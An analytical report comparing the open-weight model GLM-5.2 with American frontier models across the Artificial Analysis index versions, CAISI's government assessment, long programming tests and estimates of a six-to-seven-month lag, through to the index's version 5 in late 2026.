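Artificial Analysis labeled Fable 5's score "with Opus 4.8 fallback". This apparently means that Opus 4.8 took over when Fable 5 did not handle a request, most likely because Fable 5's safeguards had blocked it. If so, the score of 60 reflects both models' work, and Fable 5 alone would probably have scored lower, since each blocked task would have counted as a failure.

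### Where the four and five points came from

The next table compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on each component. The last two columns show the leads of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 over GLM-5.2 in index points, with a minus sign where GLM-5.2 did better.

| Component | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5's lead | Opus 4.8's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1524 | 1531 | 1638 | 0.07 | 1.14 |
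| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78 | 84.3 | – | 1.01 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40 | about 45 | 45.7 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| SciCode | 50 | 55.8 | 53.5 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| CritPt | 21 | 27.1 | 20.9 | 0.37 | 0 |
| AA-LCR | 71 | – | 67.7 | – | −0.20 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 25.1 | 57 | 46.6 | 2.55 | 1.72 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 71.9 | 14 | 64.1 | −2.32 | −0.31 |
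| Remaining tests | | | | about 0.8 | about 1.2 |
| **Total** | | | | **3.8** | **4.7** |

The totals use the more exact scores from ai-updates.pages.dev, which are 54.8 for GPT-5.5 and 55.7 for Opus 4.8. That site lists them under version 4.0, but they match the rounded scores on version 4.1. On version 4.0, Opus 4.8 scored 61.4.

Most of GPT-5.5's test results come from *GPT-5.5*, a model page that Artificial Analysis has updated since June. A new grader for Humanity's Last Exam and a longer time limit in SciCode may have changed those two results slightly. The table omits the page's results on the banking test and AA-LCR because they come from revised editions of those tests. For Opus 4.8, four results come from LLMBase, which reproduces them from Artificial Analysis, and the CritPt score comes from an AlphaNeural table that appears to be a copy of Z.ai's own.

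AA-Omniscience produced by far the largest differences between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but they nearly canceled out. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 86% of the rest, so it declined about 6 questions in 100. GLM-5.2 declined about 54 in 100. Relative to GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 gained 2.55 index points from answering more questions correctly and lost 2.32 from more often giving a wrong answer instead of declining.

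Version 4.0 weighted accuracy and non-hallucination equally. With those weights, GLM-5.2 would have been 1.6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on this test instead of 0.2 behind, so the change in weights accounts for almost two points of the gap.

The rest of GPT-5.5's lead is spread over many tests. Terminal-Bench contributed 1.0 point. Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, CritPt and GPQA Diamond together contributed 1.7, and the banking test and AA-LCR about 0.8. GPT-5.5 also generated fewer output tokens per task, 16,000 according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), compared with 43,000 for GLM-5.2.

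More of Opus 4.8's lead came from factual knowledge. It answered 46.6% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, and its hallucination rate of 35.9% (Artificial Analysis, 2026) was not much higher than GLM-5.2's 28.1%. Together, accuracy and hallucination rate put it 1.4 points ahead. Office work added 1.1 points, Humanity's Last Exam added 0.7, and Terminal-Bench and the banking test together added about 1.2. GLM-5.2 solved as many of the CritPt physics problems as Opus 4.8 and did slightly better on long documents.

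Google's models had the opposite strengths to GLM-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 50% and the best score on the Omniscience Index, 32.9, which together imply that it answered about 55% of the questions correctly. AA-Omniscience put it about 1.5 Intelligence Index points ahead of GLM-5.2, but it finished five points behind overall, so it must have trailed by about 6.5 points on the other tests.

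Office work probably explains most of that loss. On the older edition of GDPval-AA, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was about 470 Elo points behind GPT-5.5, which would be worth 4.7 index points under version 4.1's formula. Gemini 3.5 Flash was rated 1349 on the new edition, which lowered its index score by about 1.8 points relative to GLM-5.2. It was only one point behind overall, so it did better than GLM-5.2 on the other tests combined.

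### How the GDPval-AA ratings moved

GPT-5.5 had two different ratings on 16 June. The announcement of version 4.1 listed it at 1531, seven points above GLM-5.2, while Artificial Analysis's announcement of GLM-5.2 listed it at 1514, ten points below GLM-5.2. The version 4.1 announcement still named DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3 as the leading open-weight models, so its ratings probably predate GLM-5.2's entry.

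Ratings kept changing over the following month, as a comparison with those that Artificial Analysis published on 17 July shows.

| Model | 16 June | 17 July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 | 1760 | −58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1638 | 1600 | −38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1531 | 1494 | −37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1524 | 1514 | −10 |

The models themselves had not become worse. Each new model is compared with the existing ones, and the results can change every rating on the list. Several strong models joined in July, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a rating of 1748.

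Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 fell by almost the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at about 106 points. GLM-5.2 fell less, which moved it from seven points behind GPT-5.5 to 20 points ahead and narrowed its gap with Opus 4.8 from 114 points to 86.

A lead of ten Elo points is very small. By the Elo formula, the higher-rated model should win 51.4% of the comparisons, or about 113 of the 220 tasks. Ten Elo points add 0.1 points to a model's index score. Even GLM-5.2's 20-point Elo lead over GPT-5.5 in July corresponds to a win rate of only 53%. The margins of error on a later edition of the test were about as large as that lead, so the two models were level on both dates.

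Opus 4.8 had a larger lead. Judges should prefer its files to GLM-5.2's about 66% of the time at a lead of 114 points, and about 62% at 86 points. For Fable 5, the expected rate fell from 84% in June to 80% in July.

None of these changes affected the index, which uses the frozen ratings. With the July ratings, GLM-5.2 would have been about 0.3 points closer to both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and 0.5 points closer to Fable 5.

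### Why 91% of the score is not 91% of the ability

GLM-5.2's score of 51 is 91% of Opus 4.8's 56, but this percentage is a poor measure of how their abilities compare. A ratio is only meaningful on a scale with a natural zero, such as length or weight. A model scores zero on the index if it fails every test, so the level of ability that zero represents depends on how hard the tests are.

The measured gap depends heavily on which tests the index includes. GLM-5.1 scored 83% as high as Opus 4.8 on version 4.0 of the index and 71% as high on version 4.1, although neither model had changed.

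On GDPval-AA, GLM-5.2's result as a percentage of Opus 4.8's depends on where Artificial Analysis puts zero on the scale, even though the files and judgments are the same. GLM-5.2's Elo rating was 93% of Opus 4.8's. After the firm converted the ratings to scores, which involves subtracting 500, the figure was 90%. It would have been 82% if the firm had put zero at the human baseline of 1000.

Epoch AI calls the scale of its own composite index arbitrary. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have picked any two numbers. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete, as measured by the research group METR. A small percentage difference in scores can therefore mean a large difference in what models can do.

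The 91% also combines very different results. GLM-5.2 had 54% of Opus 4.8's accuracy on factual questions, matched its score on CritPt and had 105% of its score on long documents. A company that needs a model to recall facts without looking them up would find GLM-5.2 much further behind than the total suggests, but one that mainly needs it to read long contracts might not notice a gap.

Failure rates are more informative than success rates for users who have to check and repair every failed task. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5.2's score was 93% of GPT-5.5's, but it failed 22% of the attempts, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5. These users would have about 40% more repairs to do with GLM-5.2.

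## What tests outside the index found in June and July 2026

On other tests, GLM-5.2 ranged from nearly matching the best American models on sale to clearly trailing them. The US government's testers found it about as capable as an OpenAI model from six months earlier, but it performed level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on some tests of long programming projects.

### The US government's assessment

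The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2 after its release, completing the work on 8 July and publishing it on 17 July. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

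CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model at maximum effort on its own servers, so a badly configured outside host could not have lowered the scores. It used the compressed version, which Z.ai appears to serve to customers. To check that neither compression nor a wrong setting had weakened the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests. It tested versions of the American models without the extra filters that make the public versions refuse some requests.

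The table shows the main results in percent. The row for mathematics is the average of three competition tests with 143 problems in total.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fix reported problems in existing software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
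| FrontierScience | answer science olympiad questions | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Mathematics | solve competition problems | 97.3 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| CTF-Archive | solve computer security challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | exploit known flaws in a browser component | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |

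To combine such results, CAISI uses item response theory, the method behind Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results together. Its scale works like Elo ratings, with tasks in place of opponents. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving any given task. If the weaker model solves a task half of the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 10 to 1 and it succeeds 91% of the time.

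The overall estimate uses 35 models and 15 benchmarks: the nine behind the table and six older ones, including Humanity's Last Exam. Unlike a plain average, it gives little weight to tests that are too easy. A task that a model solves 97% of the time provides about a ninth as much information about its ability as one it solves half the time, so the mathematics tests hardly separate these models.

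CAISI's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each model's ability. Such intervals account for the limited number of tasks but not for the choice of benchmarks, which affected how GLM-5.2 compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead on the index. In CAISI's results, the two models were within about two percentage points of each other on everything except the security challenges, where V4 Pro's score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. On PortBench, V4 Pro was slightly ahead, though by much less than the margin of error. CAISI had no counterpart to the index's tests of office work and banking support, which accounted for much of GLM-5.2's lead.

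The American models' advantage on PortBench was too large to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Claude Opus 4.8, a gap of about three times the standard error of the difference. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on this test, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

GLM-5.2 may have lost some points on PortBench because of a token limit. Each model could use 1 million weighted tokens, with output counted in full, distinct input at 23% and total input at 2%. For example, a model would have used 792,000 if it wrote 300,000 tokens and read 400,000 distinct ones, but 20 million in total because it reread its record at every step. GLM-5.2 writes much more than GPT-5.5 on the index, so it may have reached the limit sooner.

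In computer security, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Security researchers were more favorable in a Wall Street Journal report quoted in TBPN's *Another Open Source AI Debate* (2026). They said GLM-5.2 could match the latest US models at finding security bugs, which is a different task from the ones CAISI set. ExploitBench, for example, gives the model the flaw's location.

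### Long programming tasks

Outside testers also ran GLM-5.2 on several programming tests that are harder than most of those in the index. The first three rows below come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, which names the organization that ran each evaluation. The last row comes from the test's leaderboard, DeepSWE (2026).

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
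| FrontierSWE (dominance score) | Proximal | 74.4 | 72.6 | 75.1 |
| PostTrainBench | PostTrainBench | 34.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| SWE-Marathon | Abundant AI | 13 | 12 | 26 |
| DeepSWE | Datacurve | 44 | 67 | 59 |

FrontierSWE consists of open-ended technical projects that take hours or tens of hours. GLM-5.2 ranked third, or second on Z.ai's model card, which leaves out Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.1 had scored only 30.5, so this was one of the new model's largest improvements. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September edition with 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, and a different way of scoring. Because of these changes, its results are not comparable with those from June.

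PostTrainBench gives a model a graphics chip and tests how well it can improve small language models by training them further. Sources disagree on whether GLM-5.2 came first. The model card ranks it second to Opus 4.8, which scored 37.2%. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports only 34.1% for Opus 4.8 and 30.7% for Fable 5, which puts GLM-5.2 first. Both sources list the same score for GLM-5.2, so its rank depends on which Opus 4.8 result is right.

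SWE-Marathon includes jobs such as building a compiler. GLM-5.2 succeeded half as often as Opus 4.8, but slightly more often than GPT-5.5.

GLM-5.2 did much worse relative to GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE. This test has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects, such as adding XML comparison and merging to a library. According to Epoch AI, the tasks are original and their solutions were never added to the projects, so they are less likely to be in any model's training data. The models work without internet access, and hand-written programs check whether the finished code behaves correctly. Each model attempts the full set four times.

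On the leaderboard of 20 June, GLM-5.2 ranked fifth of nine models with 44%, plus or minus two points. Fable 5 led with 70%, and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's previous model, scored 52%. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash (37%) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code (31%).

GLM-5.2 was cheaper than all the models above it, at $3.92 per attempt against $7.23 for GPT-5.5 and $13.22 for Opus 4.8. Its relative price advantage is smaller per solved task. Dividing each cost by the success rate gives about $8.90 for GLM-5.2, $10.80 for GPT-5.5 and $22.40 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 would therefore be the better choice for anyone whose failed attempts cost more than a couple of dollars to find and repair.

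The testing company Vals AI combines several tests in its Vals Index. On 17 June, it announced in *GLM 5.2 is the new open-weight SOTA on the Vals Index* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model and fifth overall, close behind Claude Opus 4.7. The model scored 65.0%, plus or minus 1.4 points, taking almost 19 minutes and costing $2.08 per test. On the individual tests listed on Vals AI's model page, it ranked from third of 60 models to 72nd of 122.

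### Human votes, office work and puzzles

Human judges rated GLM-5.2 very highly. In Code Arena's web development ranking, people vote for the better of two websites or applications built by different models. GLM-5.2 had an Elo rating of 1593, second to Fable 5's 1654 and ahead of every version of Opus 4 and GPT-5.5. By the Elo formula, voters should prefer Fable 5's work to GLM-5.2's about 59% of the time. These votes depend partly on how a page looks, and are weak evidence of whether its code would be easy to maintain.

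Arena, which runs Code Arena, also has an agent leaderboard that ranks models on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 at max effort was the best open-weight model on it, but came tenth overall. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) noted in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that it matched Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off.

AA-Briefcase tests office work and gives models much more material than GDPval-AA does. Artificial Analysis introduced it on 18 June as a test separate from the index, and kept all 91 tasks, their files and the grading criteria private. The tasks belong to four multi-week projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. A model may have to combine facts from hundreds of files, including contradictory emails and chat messages, to write a financial model or a board presentation.

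The AA-Briefcase rating combines three results. Graders check each document against a list of requirements, and compare it with another model's document for quality of analysis and for presentation. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) ranks Fable 5 first, followed by Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 scored 1266, about 90 points below Opus 4.8, at less than a quarter of Opus 4.8's cost. Opus 4.8 looked at images of its own documents about 12 times per task to check the layout, which GLM-5.2 cannot do.

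Even Fable 5 met all the requirements on only 3% of the tasks, so GLM-5.2's third place did not mean that it could do this work reliably.

GLM-5.2 scored 22.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a test in which models work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. That was close to the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at low effort. GLM-5.2 scored 70.1% on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

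### Z.ai's own figures

Z.ai itself ran most of the other tests on its model card. They include SWE-bench Pro, where it reports 62.1% for GLM-5.2, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8, and MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use on which all three models scored between 75% and 78%. Z.ai also chose the conditions, writing its own instructions for the model on SWE-bench Pro and allowing up to 2,000 turns and six hours per task on ProgramBench.

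Outsiders have repeated some of these measurements, and their results are fairly close to Z.ai's. Z.ai reports 46.2% on DeepSWE, and the test's leaderboard lists 44%. On GPQA Diamond, Z.ai reports 91.2%, while CAISI measured 91.4% and Artificial Analysis 89%. These differences are small enough to come from chance or slightly different settings.

Z.ai's choice of which tests to highlight is a more serious problem than the accuracy of the numbers. Its launch post emphasizes FrontierSWE, PostTrainBench and SWE-Marathon, and GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on all three. The post does not highlight DeepSWE, where GPT-5.5 led by more than 20 points, though the model card's table includes it.

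### The case for rough parity

David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI czar, said in late June that a Chinese open-weight model was now "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) also quotes him saying, more precisely, that GLM-5.2 was "just a tick below Opus 4.8" and level with GPT-5.5. ChinaTechNews (2026) called this "rough parity" and a change from his earlier view of the American lead.

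Sacks limited his claim to models that customers could use, which made it more defensible. This excluded Fable 5, which was unavailable at the time, and GPT-5.6, whose public release OpenAI had delayed. Among the remaining models, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA and ahead of it on AA-Briefcase, FrontierSWE and Code Arena.

But this comparison was valid for only a few days. The US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July. Parity with the available models had depended on the ban on Fable 5 and the delay of GPT-5.6 Sol, not on any limit to what American companies could build.

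Even against GPT-5.5, the claim held only for some tasks. GPT-5.5 solved about 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2 on DeepSWE and passed almost twice the share of checks on PortBench. It also correctly answered more than twice as many of the index's factual questions.

Sacks was also making a political argument, saying on the same podcast that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he responded to another Chinese model with a similar warning in July. A close race supports his case against regulation, so the test results are better evidence than his summary of them.

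### The case for a lag of six to seven months

Lambert compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. He had expected the use of open-weight models to grow rapidly once one worked as well in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Opus 4.5 did. When he tried GLM-5.2 in that tool, he found that it was the first open-weight model that "feels right" as a general agent. GLM-5.2's weights came out 204 days after Opus 4.5.

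CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.2 gives a lag of about six months. The two estimates support each other because they rest on very different evidence. Lambert judged GLM-5.2 by using it for his own work, while CAISI fitted a statistical model to 15 benchmarks. Both estimates fit the gap of six to nine months that Lambert says many people see between closed American models and open Chinese ones. He was surprised that the gap had not grown, since American companies had rapidly increased their computing power.

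Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, expected a similar lag. Shen (2026) reported in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026* that Tang told Elon Musk the company could match Fable 5 before the first quarter of 2027. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so a model that matched it on 31 December would arrive 205 days later.

The 204-day lag is a rough estimate. Lambert identified a threshold that GLM-5.2 had crossed, but the model may have been well past it, and if it was better than Opus 4.5, the true lag was shorter. His impression also came from one person's use over a few days, with minor setup problems such as sessions that broke when Claude Code tried to send images.

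A single figure for the lag also leaves out large differences between skills. CAISI's own results imply a lag of about four months in computer security, where CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. On GDPval-AA, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.5, which was less than two months old.

### The charge of tuning to benchmarks

Bindu Reddy, who heads the AI company Abacus.AI, cited internal tests to argue that GLM-5.2's scores reflected tuning to benchmarks. A developer can tune a model this way without cheating, by training it on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test. Internal tests help detect this tuning because developers cannot prepare for them, but outsiders cannot check them.

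CAISI's results, which others can examine, provide some evidence that GLM-5.2 was tuned to SWE-Bench Verified, a public test that developers have known for years. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 corresponds to roughly 60 points on that test and about 280 points on PortBench, which is private. Tuning to the public test would be expected to produce such a difference. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

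By the same calculation, however, Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by about 140 points on SWE-Bench Verified and about 130 on PortBench, so GLM-5.2 did no worse against Opus on the private test. GPT-5.5 may therefore just be unusually good at rewriting programs in another language. These conversions are approximate, because PortBench gives partial credit, while the formula assumes that a model either solves a task or fails.

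AA-Briefcase is stronger evidence against the charge. Z.ai could not have trained on its tasks, because they were private and the benchmark came out two days after the weights. According to Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 still ranked third and did better than its index score would suggest. Training on similar office tasks may have helped, but any skill the model gained that way is real if it carries over to unfamiliar projects.

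Some programmers found the same in their own work. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, used GLM-5.2 for a whole day and called it the first open model good enough to be a "daily driver". In *validator bench glm 5.2*, the developer okuvshynov had models write C++ and Zig programs that check files in two common formats, and found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.5. The test was small, and enthusiastic users are more likely to post than disappointed ones.

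Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took a position between these views in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*. He treated the benchmark scores as an upper limit on the model's quality, because open-weight models are almost always worse in other respects than their scores suggest. He still considered GLM-5.2 a large improvement on GLM-5.1 and probably the strongest open model. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, since tuning may have raised some scores but cannot easily explain the results on new and private tasks.

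### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on FrontierSWE and far behind on DeepSWE, although both benchmarks test long programming work. Version 5 of the index, which uses different tests, later showed GLM-5.2 further behind the American leaders.

PortBench counts the share of hidden checks that a program passes, so an unfinished program can earn a good part of the score, while DeepSWE gives no credit for unfinished work. This may be one reason that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were nearly equal on PortBench, while Z.ai's table shows GLM-5.2 at 46% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 8% on DeepSWE.

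Many comparisons also depend on reasoning effort. GLM-5.2 nearly always ran at max. It scored close to GPT-5.5 at low effort on ARC-AGI-2 and to Opus 4.8 without reasoning on Arena's agent leaderboard, and both American models have higher settings. A chart that lists only one setting per model may not show this.

Private questions reduce the risk of contamination, but GLM-5.2 did relatively well on one private test, AA-Briefcase, and poorly on another, PortBench. The type of task therefore explains more of the disagreement between tests than whether the tests are public.

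A gap in points is the difference between two models' scores on one test. A gap in months is the time since an American company released a model of about the same ability, and the table shows how this gap depends on the model chosen for comparison.

| Basis for the estimate | American model | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | Claude Opus 4.7 (slightly better) | April 2026 | over 2 months |
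| CAISI, computer security | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 months |
| Lambert, use in Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | almost 7 months |

Anthropic released a new Opus model about every two months in this period. Judging GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5 would therefore shorten the estimated lag by more than two months, even if the two Opus models scored only a few points apart on a test. An estimate in months is easier to understand than one in points, but it is precise only to within a couple of months.

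## From Kimi K3 to version 5: July to December 2026

GLM-5.2 lost its lead to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. It had led for 30 days, counting to the day K3 went on sale, or 41 days, counting to the day K3's weights came out. Artificial Analysis then replaced most of the tests in the index, and on version 5, published in October, the best model with downloadable weights was 26 points behind the leader. Moonshot cut the gap to 12 points a week later by releasing the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

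### How long GLM-5.2 led

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. The next day Artificial Analysis scored it 57, six points above GLM-5.2, and wrote that K3 would lead the open-weight models once Moonshot released the weights, as the company had said it planned to.

K3's weights came out on 27 July. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) indirectly supports this date. Raschka calculates that K3 was 95 days behind the proprietary models when its weights became public. Ninety-five days before 27 July was 23 April, the day Artificial Analysis named GPT-5.5 the leading model.

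A 20 July ranking of open-weight models therefore still had GLM-5.2 first, seven points ahead of the next model. It left out K3 and Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that Alibaba had previewed the day before. In this ranking, a model counts as open-weight only once anyone can download it. Until then, the maker can still delay or cancel the release.

The length of GLM-5.2's lead depends on which event ended it.

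| Event | Date | Days since 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot launches K3 | 16 July | 30 |
| Artificial Analysis publishes K3's score | 17 July | 31 |
| Moonshot releases K3's weights | 27 July | 41 |

The last count is the most consistent, because GLM-5.2's own lead began on the day its weights came out. Counting from access instead would start the lead on 13 June, when Z.ai's subscribers got the model, and make it 33 days long. By any of these counts, the lead was shorter than those of GLM-5 (55 days) and Kimi K2.6 (53 days) and longer than Kimi K2.5's (15 days).

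### K3's size and cost

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 3.7 times as many as GLM-5.2. It would take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, the format of GLM-5.2's full 1.5-terabyte download. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can run the compressed version of GLM-5.2 but has only about 1.1 terabytes of graphics memory, so users with one such server could not switch to K3.

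K3 was also more expensive to use. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2. An average task in the index cost $0.94 with K3 and $0.32 with GLM-5.2 on the same day. K3 generated fewer output tokens over the whole index than GLM-5.2 did, 132 million compared with 140 million, so longer answers do not explain the difference.

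Part of K3's six-point advantage came from factual knowledge, GLM-5.2's clearest weakness. K3 answered 46% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with 25% for GLM-5.2, a difference worth 1.7 index points. K3's higher hallucination rate, 51% against 28%, reduced that gain by 0.9 points. Office work added about 1.4 points, and the other tests must account for the remaining four or so.

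### Versions 4.1.1, 4.2 and 4.3

Artificial Analysis released version 4.1.1 on 6 August. It kept the same nine tests but used newer grading models and a corrected banking test, and GLM-5.2's score rose from 51 to 53. Willison (2026) confirms the new score in a post of 17 August and gives Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B a score of 52. Two months after GLM-5.2's release, a model with about one twenty-eighth as many parameters was one point behind it.

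The new grading seems to have raised the strongest models' scores more than most. Kimi K3 went from 57 to 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 59 to 61. Rounding may exaggerate these gains slightly.

Version 4.2 followed on 4 September. Artificial Analysis had meant to save the changes for version 5, but brought some forward because new models were appearing so quickly. It removed GPQA Diamond and added two tests. One was AA-Briefcase, the private test of office work on which GLM-5.2 had come third in June. The other was Surge AI's GDP.pdf, in which a model answers questions about long professional documents and gets credit only if it meets every requirement.

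Tests with private questions or answers now made up 40% of the index, with AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience at 15% each and CritPt at 10%. The firm said it made the changes to make the tasks more realistic and give developers less opportunity to game the results. Moonshot ranked fifth among the companies on this version and Z.ai sixth, ahead of Google.

Later in September, version 4.3 raised the private share to 45%. Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 private tasks set in simulated business software such as email, spreadsheets and customer databases. A model earns partial credit for each objective it completes, but gets zero for the task if it breaks a rule. The firm also switched to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder edition of the command-line test.

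The table compares several models' scores across versions of the index. Most of the version 4.1.1 scores come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in The Batch, but the one for GLM-5.3-Flash comes from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*. A dash marks a missing score.

| Model | Type | 4.1 | 4.1.1 | 4.3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | proprietary | – | 63 | 51 | – |
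| GPT-5.6 Sol | proprietary | 59 | 61 | 47 | – |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 57 | 60 | 42 or more | – |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | – | 60 | 42 or more | 32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | open-weight | – | 57 | 42 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 51 | 53 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | open-weight | – | 53 | 36 | – |

GLM-5.2 probably has no score on version 5. When Raschka updated his gallery of 110 models in early November, only 15 had a version 5 score. The website Globaia stopped using the index for its long-run chart that month because version 5 covered only the newest models. GLM-5.2 would probably score in the twenties if Artificial Analysis tested it again, since GLM-5.3, an improved version of the same model, scored 32 at max effort and 23 at low.

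### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further, keeping the same architecture and 753 billion parameters. It scored 60 on version 4.1.1 of the index, level with Kimi K3 and seven points above GLM-5.2. This supports the view that training, rather than architecture, also produced most of GLM-5.2's gain over GLM-5.1.

The additional training used reinforcement learning on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. In one task, the model had to find what had slowed down a machine-learning program, fix it, and prove that the program now ran faster without producing worse results. Z.ai's developers could not build enough workspaces, so they had AI agents build many of them. Another agent graded the model's attempts. Z.ai checked each grader by giving it a correct solution and an untouched or unfinished one, and used its verdicts only if it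 accepted the first and rejected the second.

GLM-5.3 was also much better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software, scoring 54.4% to GLM-5.2's 24.4% on Z.ai's own run of ExploitBench. Z.ai therefore planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while security companies tested the model. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, the weights come with Z.ai's own license, which restricts commercial use. GLM-5.2's MIT license had no such restrictions, and Z.ai used it again for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters.

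### Version 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 on 27 October. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the score, and private tests make up 60%. The firm dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, three of the nine tests behind GLM-5.2's score of 51. It added two:

- FrontierCode 2.0, from the company Cognition, has 132 private programming tasks in real open-source projects. The grading asks whether the people who maintain the project would accept the change, and one serious fault reduces the score for the attempt to zero.
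- Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 public tasks in which a model carries out scientific research on a command line.

HLE-Diamond, a revised selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, replaced the full exam. The firm now used only 40 of CritPt's physics problems, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The highest-scoring models that anyone could download were GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both with 32. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, scored higher, with 36.

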